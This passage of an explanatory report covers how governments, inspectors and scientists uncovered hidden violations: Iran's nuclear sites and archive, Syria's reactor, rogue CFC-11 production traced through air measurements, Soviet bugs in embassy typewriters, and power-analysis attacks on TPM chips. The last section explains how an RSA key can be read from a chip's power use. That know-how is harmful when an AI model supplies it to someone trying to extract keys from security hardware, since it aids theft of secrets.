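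Governments also knew about a second Iranian enrichment plant, at Fordow, and a reactor in Syria before the public did. The dates below also cover the files on Iran's past weapons work that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse.

| Secret | When outside governments knew | When the public heard | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant at Natanz | Suspected from about the end of 2001 | 14 August 2002 | Centrifuges, in February 2003 |
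| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | Before September 2007 | April 2008, in detail | Uranium particles, in 2008 |
| Enrichment plant at Fordow | Before September 2009 | 25 September 2009 | An unfinished plant, in October 2009 |
| Full extent of Iran's weapons work up to 2003 | Parts of it for years, much more from early 2018 | 30 April 2018 | Uranium particles at an undeclared site, in 2019 |

### Who found Natanz

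The NCRI is closely linked to the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an armed opposition movement. At a press conference in Washington, its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear facilities and buying equipment through front companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). The facility at Arak was to make heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a state produce plutonium. The NCRI wrongly said that the facility at Natanz would make reactor fuel.

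Many people still credit the group with discovering both sites. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on his blog, Arms Control Wonk. He relies mainly on a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered the nuclear industry. Hibbs reported that American analysts had spent about a year gathering evidence for their suspicions from reconnaissance images and information on Iran's purchases. Around the middle of 2002, before the NCRI spoke, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates. A few IAEA staff then started studying commercial satellite photographs of the sites. ElBaradei later confirmed the timing.

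The NCRI was very probably not the first to know about the sites. According to a Reuters report on a later NCRI announcement, the IAEA was unaware of them in August 2002, but Hibbs's account is more detailed and has ElBaradei's support.

Where the NCRI got its information is much less clear. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the group, which garbled them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. John Negroponte, a former American intelligence chief, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran, and the NCRI cited sources in Tehran when it announced another site. The group's mistake about Natanz could have come from a leak that lost details on the way or from an Iranian who had seen the building work without knowing its purpose, so it does not settle the question.

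Private researchers corrected the mistake. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, with first publicly identifying the site as a centrifuge plant. She did so in December 2002 using commercial satellite images, which CNN broadcast. The next day, the State Department endorsed the accusation and said that Iran clearly meant to bury the plant, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*. Outsiders could therefore use satellite images to work out what a suspicious building was for, once somebody had told them where it was.

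American officials had a plausible motive for leaking information about Natanz to a dissident group, though that is not evidence that they did. Lewis points to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which reports that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and left him in place to identify Khan's customers, including Iran. An official announcement about Natanz might have made Khan look for an informer, while a dissident group's press conference was less likely to.

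### What the inspectors could add

ElBaradei's team saw a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and underground halls intended for 50,000 more. Iran also confirmed that it was building the heavy-water plant. None of this was clearly illegal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment, and the rules Iran had then accepted did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

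Environmental samples did more to discredit Iran's account. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium and measure how enriched they are. Iran had said that it developed its centrifuges without foreign help and had never tested them with uranium, but in 2003 the IAEA reported finding particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Natanz. Iran then said that the particles had arrived on imported parts. Later comparisons largely supported this explanation, which meant that Iran's claim about foreign help was false. In October 2003 Iran also admitted that it had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which broke its safeguards agreement.

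The exiles and the spies supplied a location. About sixteen months after the first American briefing, the inspectors established the violation with evidence that other laboratories could check.

### Fordow and a secret that had stopped being one

Western intelligence services found Iran's next enrichment plant while Iran was still digging it into a mountain near Qom, but they kept the discovery secret. On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying that it was building a second plant. Four days later, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown made the American, French and British intelligence public. Bowen, Dover and Goodman, introducing a journal issue on intelligence and proliferation, attribute the timing to Iran's discovery that foreign services had identified the site.

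The three leaders had little left to protect by then. If they had stayed silent, Iran could have presented its declaration of the plant as voluntary.

Inspectors visited in late October and found an unfinished plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none installed. Obama had said its size did not fit a peaceful programme. Iran told the inspectors it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, because of threats of attack, but the IAEA had commercial satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The date mattered legally because Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them. In March 2007 it announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule, and the IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule on its own.

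### The archive

Early in 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu revealed the theft on television on 30 April. Donald Trump had until 12 May to decide whether to stay in the 2015 nuclear deal, which had relaxed sanctions in return for limits on Iran's enrichment. Netanyahu appealed to him directly and said the deal was "based on lies" (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Trump withdrew on 8 May.

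Israel later briefed a group from Harvard. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) conclude that between 1999 and 2003 Iran had an approved and budgeted plan, Project AMAD, to build five nuclear weapons and test one underground. According to the Israeli officials, Iran had finished its design and was preparing to manufacture the weapons when its leaders stopped most of the work in late 2003. Iran mainly lacked the enriched uranium. The IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran never got past studying feasibility and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues say this was incorrect.

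The intelligence services had also missed the purpose of a tunnel at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, which Iran had dug for casting and machining the uranium parts of its bombs. Israel and the United States knew about the tunnel but had not realised that it had anything to do with nuclear weapons. Environmental samples might not have helped, because Iran practised with tungsten instead of uranium, apparently to avoid leaving traces. But spies and inspectors together had found nearly all of Iran's work on producing nuclear material, the hardest part of making a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* likewise treats the files as adding detail to activities that the IAEA had already reported.

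Iran calls the archive a fake, and its UN mission said the idea that Iran would leave such papers in a warehouse was "laughably absurd". Arnold and colleagues found the archive convincing because it was detailed and matched what was already public. But they saw only documents that Israeli officials had chosen, none of them read Farsi, and they had no experts in authenticating documents. They also could not rule out that other papers in the collection showed some of the work more favorably.

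Israel gave the IAEA a complete copy after the two spent months arranging for only cleared staff from nuclear-armed states to see the weapon designs. Meanwhile, Iran seems to have acted on Netanyahu's speech. Satellite images show trucks emptying a different warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of Tehran, in the months after the speech. Netanyahu named that warehouse as a store for nuclear equipment in September 2018, but inspectors did not get there until 2019. They still found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared, and samples from two other undeclared sites in 2020 also contained uranium.

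These particles are better evidence than the papers, because they came from the IAEA's own samples. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, largely because Iran had not explained the uranium particles at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. Israeli intelligence had stolen the programme's files, but Israel Hayom (2025), relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that by that spring Israeli analysts feared they might not notice in time if Iran began assembling a weapon.

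### The CIA's offers to Iranian scientists

American intelligence tried to get information from Iran's nuclear scientists. In 2026 *The New Yorker* published an account by Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, and Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* reprints long passages from it. Chalker said that the Pentagon had suggested killing important Iranian scientists and that the CIA proposed recruiting them first. He typically had about ten minutes with each scientist. He offered the man and his family a comfortable life in the United States, and told him he would be assassinated if he refused. According to the article, three-quarters of those Chalker approached agreed to cooperate.

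A more senior CIA official confirmed the outline of this account, and the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in 2007 that the programme, called Brain Drain, existed. Former officials said that the CIA sometimes gave Israel information that helped it find and kill a scientist. Chalker believes that the scientists who turned him down were killed, but the reporter, David Kirkpatrick, found no evidence that the United States killed any of them, and the American government has denied doing so.

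Chalker also says his information laid the groundwork for the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2015 deal and the American air strikes of 2025. This claim is much harder to check, and he had reasons to play up his career. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* notes that he wanted to repair his reputation after a damaging lawsuit and probably hoped for new clients, though it describes the essentials of his story as well corroborated. A former senior CIA officer told SpyTalk that parts of the account could put defectors at risk.

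Threatening scientists with death may produce many recruits, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate what they know, as the hope of asylum may have done for Curveball. The recruits evidently did not tell the CIA everything. Arnold and colleagues ask why services that had penetrated the Iranian programme so deeply still missed the tunnel's purpose and the decision to build weapons. Perhaps none of the recruits had worked on those parts of the programme, just as few employees of the Soviet institutes knew what their work was for.

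### Why a government that knows may say nothing

Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007 after concluding that it was a reactor for making plutonium. According to Bowen, Dover and Goodman, Israel reportedly found it by reviewing old intelligence after failing to notice Libya's nuclear purchases. According to a 2009 Associated Press report, an Iranian defector provided a tip. Israel told Washington before the attack, but neither government explained the target publicly until American officials gave a detailed briefing in April 2008. The officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found uranium particles, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been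 a reactor.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) offer a more general explanation for such silences. A state that catches another breaking the rules often wants to expose the violation, but doing so may reveal how it found out. In their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, they call the political gain from exposure the "incrimination benefit" and the harm from other people's reactions the "adaptation cost". For example, after Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the remains scattered.

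A state faces a dilemma only if disclosing its intelligence would both help and harm it. If the target already knows how it is being watched, or cannot do anything about it, disclosure does little harm. Fordow is a good example. Leaving out the sensitive details does not usually solve the dilemma, because other governments know that states lie about their rivals, so they want to see proof.

An international agency that can keep secrets gives the state another choice. Let B be the incrimination benefit, C the adaptation cost of telling the whole world, and c the smaller cost of telling only the agency. The state will go public only if B is greater than C. If the agency's verdict is worth about as much to it as a public accusation, it will tell the agency whenever B is greater than c. The agency therefore hears from the states for which

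c < B < C

and which would otherwise have said nothing. It can check the information, send inspectors and publish its conclusion without the evidence behind it. The American briefing on Natanz in mid-2002 looks like a case of this.

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on when states gave intelligence to the IAEA, and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency began protecting intelligence more strongly, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their replication files draw on records from the CIA, the IAEA and several public archives.

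The finding about sharing is easy to believe because it follows closely from the incentives, but the finding about facilities is harder to interpret. The IAEA's failure in Iraq led it to seek more intelligence, but also led to wider inspection rights and made governments more worried about hidden programmes. All of these changes could have discouraged states from building secret plants. The theory also depends on the agency being able to keep secrets, but Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that the stolen files show Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask or where they wanted to go.

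Some critics object to the IAEA relying on intelligence from member states. Hans Blix, who ran the agency during the Iraq inspections, wanted states to give it intelligence, but he also thought inspectors could not have a decent relationship with a country that sees intelligence officers among them. Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA's use of Information* (2013) quotes him on this and argues that the IAEA will lose its credibility if it relies on national agencies. Russia's representative raised similar concerns in 2014, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Carnegie and Carson concede that a state supplying secrets can choose which ones to share, and so influence whom the agency investigates.

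Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts the risks of sharing intelligence with inspectors but considers it essential. Intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of a hidden site, and inspectors have the legitimacy to enter it and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Natanz and Fordow both support his argument, because inspectors did not find either site on their own and intelligence services could not have openly taken samples there.

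### When publicity weakens the rules

A government may also hide a violation to protect the agreement. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that publicity can damage a set of rules in two ways. If states learn that cheating is common, they expect less disgrace if they cheat too. And if a state learns that a rival is building a dangerous weapon, it may decide that it needs one as well.

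They model this as a game with three players: a possible violator, an enforcer who can see what the violator does, and another state that cannot. The enforcer also knows how severely it can punish. If the violator cheats, the enforcer decides whether to reveal it. When punishment is likely to work, the enforcer reveals the violation, the violator probably backs down, and the third state is reassured. When punishment will not work, the enforcer does better to keep quiet, because revealing the violation would only show the third state that cheating succeeds, and that state may then cheat as well.

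Declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation fit this pattern. Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders obscured another country's nuclear progress when they thought they could no longer reverse it and expected it to provoke other countries. Otherwise they shared what they knew. But states that suspect such concealment may stop trusting anyone to enforce the rules.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government is withholding evidence to protect its intelligence or because it fears how another country would react. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme, and did not publish them. Carnegie and Carson use this as an example of protecting intelligence, but a government that feared India's reaction might have behaved the same way. In either case, the public has to wait for a dissident, a leak or a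 change in the government's interests to learn about the deception.

### Human sources and hidden stocks

A finished bomb doesn't need the large halls, heavy electricity supply and imported parts that can reveal an enrichment plant. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies considered how outsiders might find weapons or nuclear material that a state had left out of its declaration. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* concludes that the "surest way" to find a secret store is through human intelligence, such as a leak from someone who knows about it.

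Hidden nuclear weapons are hard to find, mostly for physical reasons. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. Detectors can pick up their radiation only within about 100 metres, and shielding easily blocks it. A few people could look after the store, and ordinary vans could move its contents. Satellite images can show the distinctive bunkers in which states normally keep nuclear weapons, but a cheating state would avoid those. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2019) argues similarly that Iran would probably make bomb material at secret plants, because inspectors would almost certainly notice if it used its known ones.

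The committee used "surest" to compare methods, and did not promise that an informant would appear. It warned against assuming a high probability of finding hidden stocks. It suggested improving the odds with confidential interviews, laws requiring people to report violations, and immunity for those who report them. A cheating government would respond by screening its staff, but it could never be completely sure of their loyalty.

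An informant can show that a state is hiding something, but the absence of informants does not show that it isn't. For that, the committee turned to records. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contain 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If its records show 4 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and 996 kilograms of leftovers, the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the same amount:

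4 × 0.90 + 996 × 0.0035 ≈ 3.6 + 3.5 = 7.1 kilograms

If the plant had secretly made more bomb-grade uranium, the books would not balance unless somebody had falsified them.

After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them, IAEA inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day, interviewed former staff, and tested samples of the leftover material. They found no sign of missing material. Conditions were about as good as an auditor could hope for, because the government opened its sites and handed over its records. Even so, the calculation had a margin of error of up to 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

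## Banned CFC-11 emissions traced by atmospheric scientists

The IAEA could check South Africa's uranium accounts only because the government handed over its records and let inspectors in. In 2018 atmospheric scientists did a similar calculation for CFC-11, a banned gas, using air samples from remote places, and concluded that somebody was making it in secret. They did not need to enter the country responsible or know which one it was.

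CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to expand insulating foam. It drifts into the upper atmosphere, where it breaks down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to phase out CFC production by 2010. Each government reports its country's production to the Ozone Secretariat, a United Nations office with no inspectors of its own. According to these reports, world production of CFC-11 fell from about 100,000 tonnes in 1994 to about 100 tonnes in 2014.

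### A decline that slowed down

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at twelve remote sites between northern Canada and the South Pole. About once a week, staff fill pairs of flasks with clean air and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. Automatic instruments at half the sites also test the air several times a day.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Forecasters had expected the decline to speed up, because old foams and equipment should have had less and less gas left to leak. The change of about 1 ppt a year was small, but all three of NOAA's measurement systems detected it.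 Repeated tests of stored air suggest that one of these systems had stayed consistent to within 0.1 ppt since 2010.

### Working out emissions from the air

Chemists can estimate how much of a gas people are emitting if they know how much is in the air and how fast nature destroys it. Let B be the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, τ its average lifetime and E the yearly emissions. Then

yearly change in B = E − B/τ

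and therefore

E = B/τ + yearly change in B

Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years in their main calculation. Without any emissions, the concentration would fall by 1/57.5 of its value each year, or about 1.7%. If it falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. One ppt of CFC-11 spread through the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so a rough version of the sum looks like this:

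| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | About 230 ppt |
| Yearly fall expected with no emissions | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| Yearly fall measured | 2.1 ppt | 1.0 ppt |
| Difference, made up by emissions | 2.2 ppt | 3.0 ppt |
| The same in tonnes a year | 53,000 | 72,000 |

Montzka and colleagues used a more careful model, which treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately. They estimated CFC-11 emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

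CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is likely between 43 and 67 years. This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate of total emissions, but it adds only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the increase, because a shorter lifetime raises the estimates for both periods by similar amounts.

### Ruling out other causes

Changes in the winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11. The gas breaks down mostly in the stratosphere, so its concentration falls more slowly when winds carry less of it there. Montzka and colleagues tested this explanation with detailed models that followed the recorded weather, and found that changes in the winds could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

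The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres was better evidence of new emissions. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so recent emissions build up in the north. After 2012 the difference grew by 50%. Slower mixing could explain this only if the mixing time had risen from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of other industrial gases showed that it had changed by less than 10%.

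Old foams and equipment were the other obvious possible source. In 2008 they held an estimated 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 and would have had to leak about 4% of it to account for that year's emissions. If they had also supplied all the emissions since then, the stock would have shrunk to about 960,000 tonnes by 2016, and about 7% of it would have had to escape that year. There is no clear reason for the leak rate to nearly double. Demolishing old buildings releases the gas, but experts expected these emissions to rise slowly, starting in the developed countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions had been falling. Factories can also make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not much, and they should capture most of it.

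That left new production that no government had reported. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who had not worked on the study, called it "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press (2018).

The emissions had started to rise in about 2013, but that year's estimate was only slightly higher than usual and had a wide margin of error. The change became clear only after several more years of data. *Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017 and published it on 16 May 2018, so outsiders knew of the suspected violation at least six months before the public did.

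### What the foam makers said

Montzka and colleagues had one clue that the emissions came from East Asia. In autumn, winds carry pollution from the region to NOAA's observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall there in step with other chemicals that East Asian industry emits in large amounts. But Hawaii is thousands of kilometres from Asia, and the researchers said their data could not firmly identify the source.

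The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which investigates and campaigns against environmental crime, then contacted companies in China. BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* reported that EIA first identified eight companies in four provinces that used CFC-11 to make foam, and that the *New York Times* corroborated the finding. By the time EIA published *Blowing It* on 9 July 2018, it had identified 18 companies in ten provinces. Global Insulation, a trade publication, reported that EIA had contacted 25 companies.

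The companies gave EIA information that air samples could not provide. They said that most of the industry still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. Traders said that some companies produced the gas themselves, while others bought it from factories at undisclosed locations. EIA learned this without a defector. Avipsa Mahapatra, who worked on the investigation, told UPI (2018) that the companies were "quite blasé" about confirming that they used CFC-11.

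EIA overstated its evidence when it said that its information, from a sample of 25 companies, proved conclusively that the practice was widespread, since a company that breaks a rule has a reason to say that everyone else does too. Later that year, EIA had a laboratory test foam that some of the companies had provided, and the tests found CFC-11. This confirmed that these companies used the gas, but did not show how many others did or who had made the gas.

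### Stations downwind of China

In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published measurements from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The concentration of CFC-11 jumped when polluted air passed over the stations, and the jumps got bigger after 2012. Rigby told Science News that stations outside Asia had recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their regions.

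To locate the source, the researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements. They wrote in Dialogue Earth that the increase came mainly from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the surrounding area. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60% of the worldwide increase.

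The University of Bristol acknowledged in its announcement that the study could not show which industry was responsible. The interviews had already pointed to foam, but they were a much less reliable guide to the amount. EIA had calculated that the use its sources described could explain most of the worldwide increase. Rigby's estimate is roughly compatible with that, though it covers only eastern China.

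### China's response

China began inspecting factories soon after EIA's report, and its plastics industry association urged companies to boycott illegal foaming chemicals. By November 2018 the government had begun a nationwide enforcement campaign and closed at least one factory that was making CFC-11, according to EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018). Chinese officials told treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019 that inspectors had found banned substances, according to a Swiss research institute's press release carried by the German news service idw. The officials also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities.

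China responded more quickly and openly than the Soviet Union or Iraq did to similar accusations. The evidence pointed to companies breaking Chinese law rather than to a secret state programme, so the government could act without admitting to deception.

Emissions then fell. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that the world emitted 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 less than the year before and close to the average for 2008–2012. They used data from NOAA and a second, independent network. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other pollutants. A companion study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), used data from the Korean and Japanese stations and found that the region's emissions had also returned to their earlier level, about 5,000 tonnes in 2019.

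Montzka and colleagues think that stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions. The timing fits, since the difference between the hemispheres began to shrink around mid-2018, although weather changes make the date uncertain. The pandemic can't explain the fall because emissions had dropped before it began. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that China has also phased out a related gas.

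Chinese inspectors found very small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied, and the difference remains unexplained. Total production must have been larger still, because much of the gas stays trapped in building foam, where air measurements cannot detect it. Montzka and colleagues estimated that factories somewhere made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. By 2020 this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock in foams, which will go on leaking for many years. The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas escaped during manufacture.

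### Why outsiders could find it

A ban on CFC-11 is unusually easy to check from abroad because the gas has no natural source and lasts for decades, long enough to spread around the world. A government that keeps inspectors out of a factory still cannot stop the gas from leaving the country. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk also travelled on the wind, but Meselson's team had to go there to trace it. Most secret activities leave even less for distant scientists to measure. A hidden bomb gives off almost nothing, and a cluster of AI chips produces mainly heat.

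NOAA's stations had also been collecting air for more than two decades before anyone suspected a violation, so the researchers could compare the new trend with an established one. They had a clear prediction to test because governments had reported almost no production. If the treaty had allowed a large and varying amount, an extra 13,000 tonnes a year would have been much harder to notice.

NOAA put the data on a public server, and other groups could check the result against their own stations. Unlike intelligence services, the scientists had no informants or secret techniques to protect by staying silent. A producer who read the paper could avoid detection only by capturing the gas or making less of it.

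### Regions with no station nearby

Remote stations can detect a rise in global emissions, but locating the source requires a station close enough to catch a plume before it disperses. Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of eastern China, but they could not cover the rest of the country well, and large parts of the world had no comparable station. As a result, scientists traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China but could not locate the source of the rest. Eastern China also accounted for only about 60% of the later fall, with a margin of error of 30 percentage points, so emissions probably declined in other places that nobody has identified.

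A violation in one of those places could still show up in the global average, but only if its emissions exceeded the uncertainty in the yearly estimates, which was typically a few thousand tonnes. Even then, scientists would not know who was responsible.

In 2021 Ray Weiss of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography said the treaty's members were taking steps to extend measurements to more regions (University of Bristol, 2021). Progress since then has been poor. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, at a meeting in Kigali, governments discussed building stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements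 for host countries. The Ozone Secretariat recorded no decision.

At the same meeting, members considered a mismatch between the amount of HFC-23 in the air and the emissions that governments report. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. The members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

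## Secret hardware attacks by states and how they came out

Unlike a factory that makes CFC-11, a government that tampers with a machine or learns to extract keys from a chip may release nothing that distant scientists could measure, but outsiders have still learned of some of these attacks. As far as anyone knows, none of the attackers described here was trying to fool a treaty inspector, but they used methods that a dishonest prover would want: implants hidden in someone else's equipment, the theft of keys from security chips, and a hardware function that the chip's maker had never documented.

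### Bugs in the embassy's typewriters

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence collected text from electric typewriters at American diplomatic posts. The Americans eventually found thirteen bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's history of the case (Maneki, 2012). Until then, they had believed that the Soviets used only hidden microphones, like the one inside a carved American seal that hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952.

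The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a ball covered in raised characters. When the typist presses a key, metal arms turn and tilt the ball so that the right character hits the paper. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors inside a metal bar detected the magnets' movements, which depended on the character typed.

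The implant compressed each pattern into four binary digits, stored up to eight characters, and sent them by radio to a nearby listening post. Four binary digits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters must have shared a code. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball doesn't turn or tilt for them. NSA analysts worked out how Soviet listeners could probably have filled the gaps using the laws of probability. For example, if a code could stand for several letters, a listener would choose the one that made a likely word.

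The implants were very hard to detect. The bar looked like a single piece of metal. The radio bursts were too short for the Americans' older scanners to recognise and used the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. The listeners could also switch the implants off remotely while an inspection team was in the building.

American inspectors came close to finding the bugs in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but couldn't work out its purpose. A technician also examined typewriters that year. He assumed that a bug would draw on the typewriter's own electricity supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and a few other electrical parts. Maneki explains that he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time, although by her own dates a typewriter with a mains-powered bug had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977. The Soviets also banned their own staff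 from using electric typewriters for secret documents, which in hindsight was another clue.

### An ally's warning

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. Maneki does not name the government. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, identifies it as France, whose intelligence service had found the bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy that January. NSA analysts examined the device and saw that making it had required a large, modern manufacturing operation. They reasoned that the Soviets would not have built such an operation for one bug, and that the United States was an even more likely target.

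President Ronald Reagan approved a search of the embassy in February 1984. The NSA decided to replace nearly everything that plugged into a wall and examine the old equipment in the United States, where Soviet agents could not interfere. The ambassador learned of the plan from a handwritten note and told his staff that they were getting an upgrade. NSA staff moved about ten tons of equipment in and eleven tons out, mostly by hand, because the Soviets had switched off the lift for maintenance.

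The NSA also had to prevent Soviet agents from bugging the replacements. Its technicians took every new machine apart and X-rayed it to create a record for later comparison. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviet Union could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples in the crates' wrapping, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened the doors. These precautions were reasonable because Soviet agents had probably installed the typewriter bugs while Soviet customs held the machines, and a skilled technician could do the job in half an hour. A verifier that sends monitoring equipment to a rival's territory would face a similar risk of tampering.

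About 25 people searched the returned equipment, many of them expecting to find a bug in a cipher machine. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found the implant. He later attributed the find to luck, because he could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had bugs, and trained searchers then found ten more at the two posts.

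The public learned of the bugging on 25 March 1985, when CBS News reported it using unnamed sources. The CIA's director, William Casey, was furious and demanded a list of everyone the NSA had briefed, but the list was too long for him to find the leaker. Magazines then tried to explain the device and got it wrong. *Discover*, for example, suggested that a microphone had recorded how long the ball took to reach each letter. The NSA released its own history more than two decades after the discovery.

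An ally had a similar bug in its possession in January 1983, the NSA had proof in July 1984, and the public got a roughly accurate account eight months later. Nobody established what the Soviets had read. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the bugged machines.

University researchers could hardly have made this discovery. The only evidence was inside sixteen particular typewriters, in buildings that outsiders could not enter, and a Selectric bought from a shop would have contained no implant. The flaws behind TEE.fail, by contrast, exist in every processor of the affected types, so anyone who buys one can look for them.

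### Keys read from a chip's power use

The CIA sponsored a secret annual conference, the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, where researchers discussed ways to break the security of commercial electronics. A talk on 16 March 2010 covered the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores secret keys and helps detect changes to a computer's start-up software. According to the abstract, which The Intercept published as *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015), the researchers had attacked TPMs from five makers by measuring the chips' power use.

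A chip's power use varies slightly with the operation it is performing, and sometimes the operations depend on the secret key. In the RSA encryption system, a chip raises a number m to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n. A simple way to do this goes through the binary digits of d from left to right. After the first digit, the chip squares its running result for every digit, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by m. Suppose d is 13, which is 1101 in binary:

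| Digit of d | What the chip does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with m | m |
| 1 | Squares, then multiplies | m³ |
| 0 | Squares | m⁶ |
| 1 | Squares, then multiplies | m¹³ |

If multiplying looks different from squaring on a graph of the chip's power use, an attacker can see the sequence of operations, such as "square, multiply, square, square, multiply", and read the key from it. Real chips are noisier, and their designers try to hide such patterns, so attackers may have to record many operations and look for statistical traces of the key.

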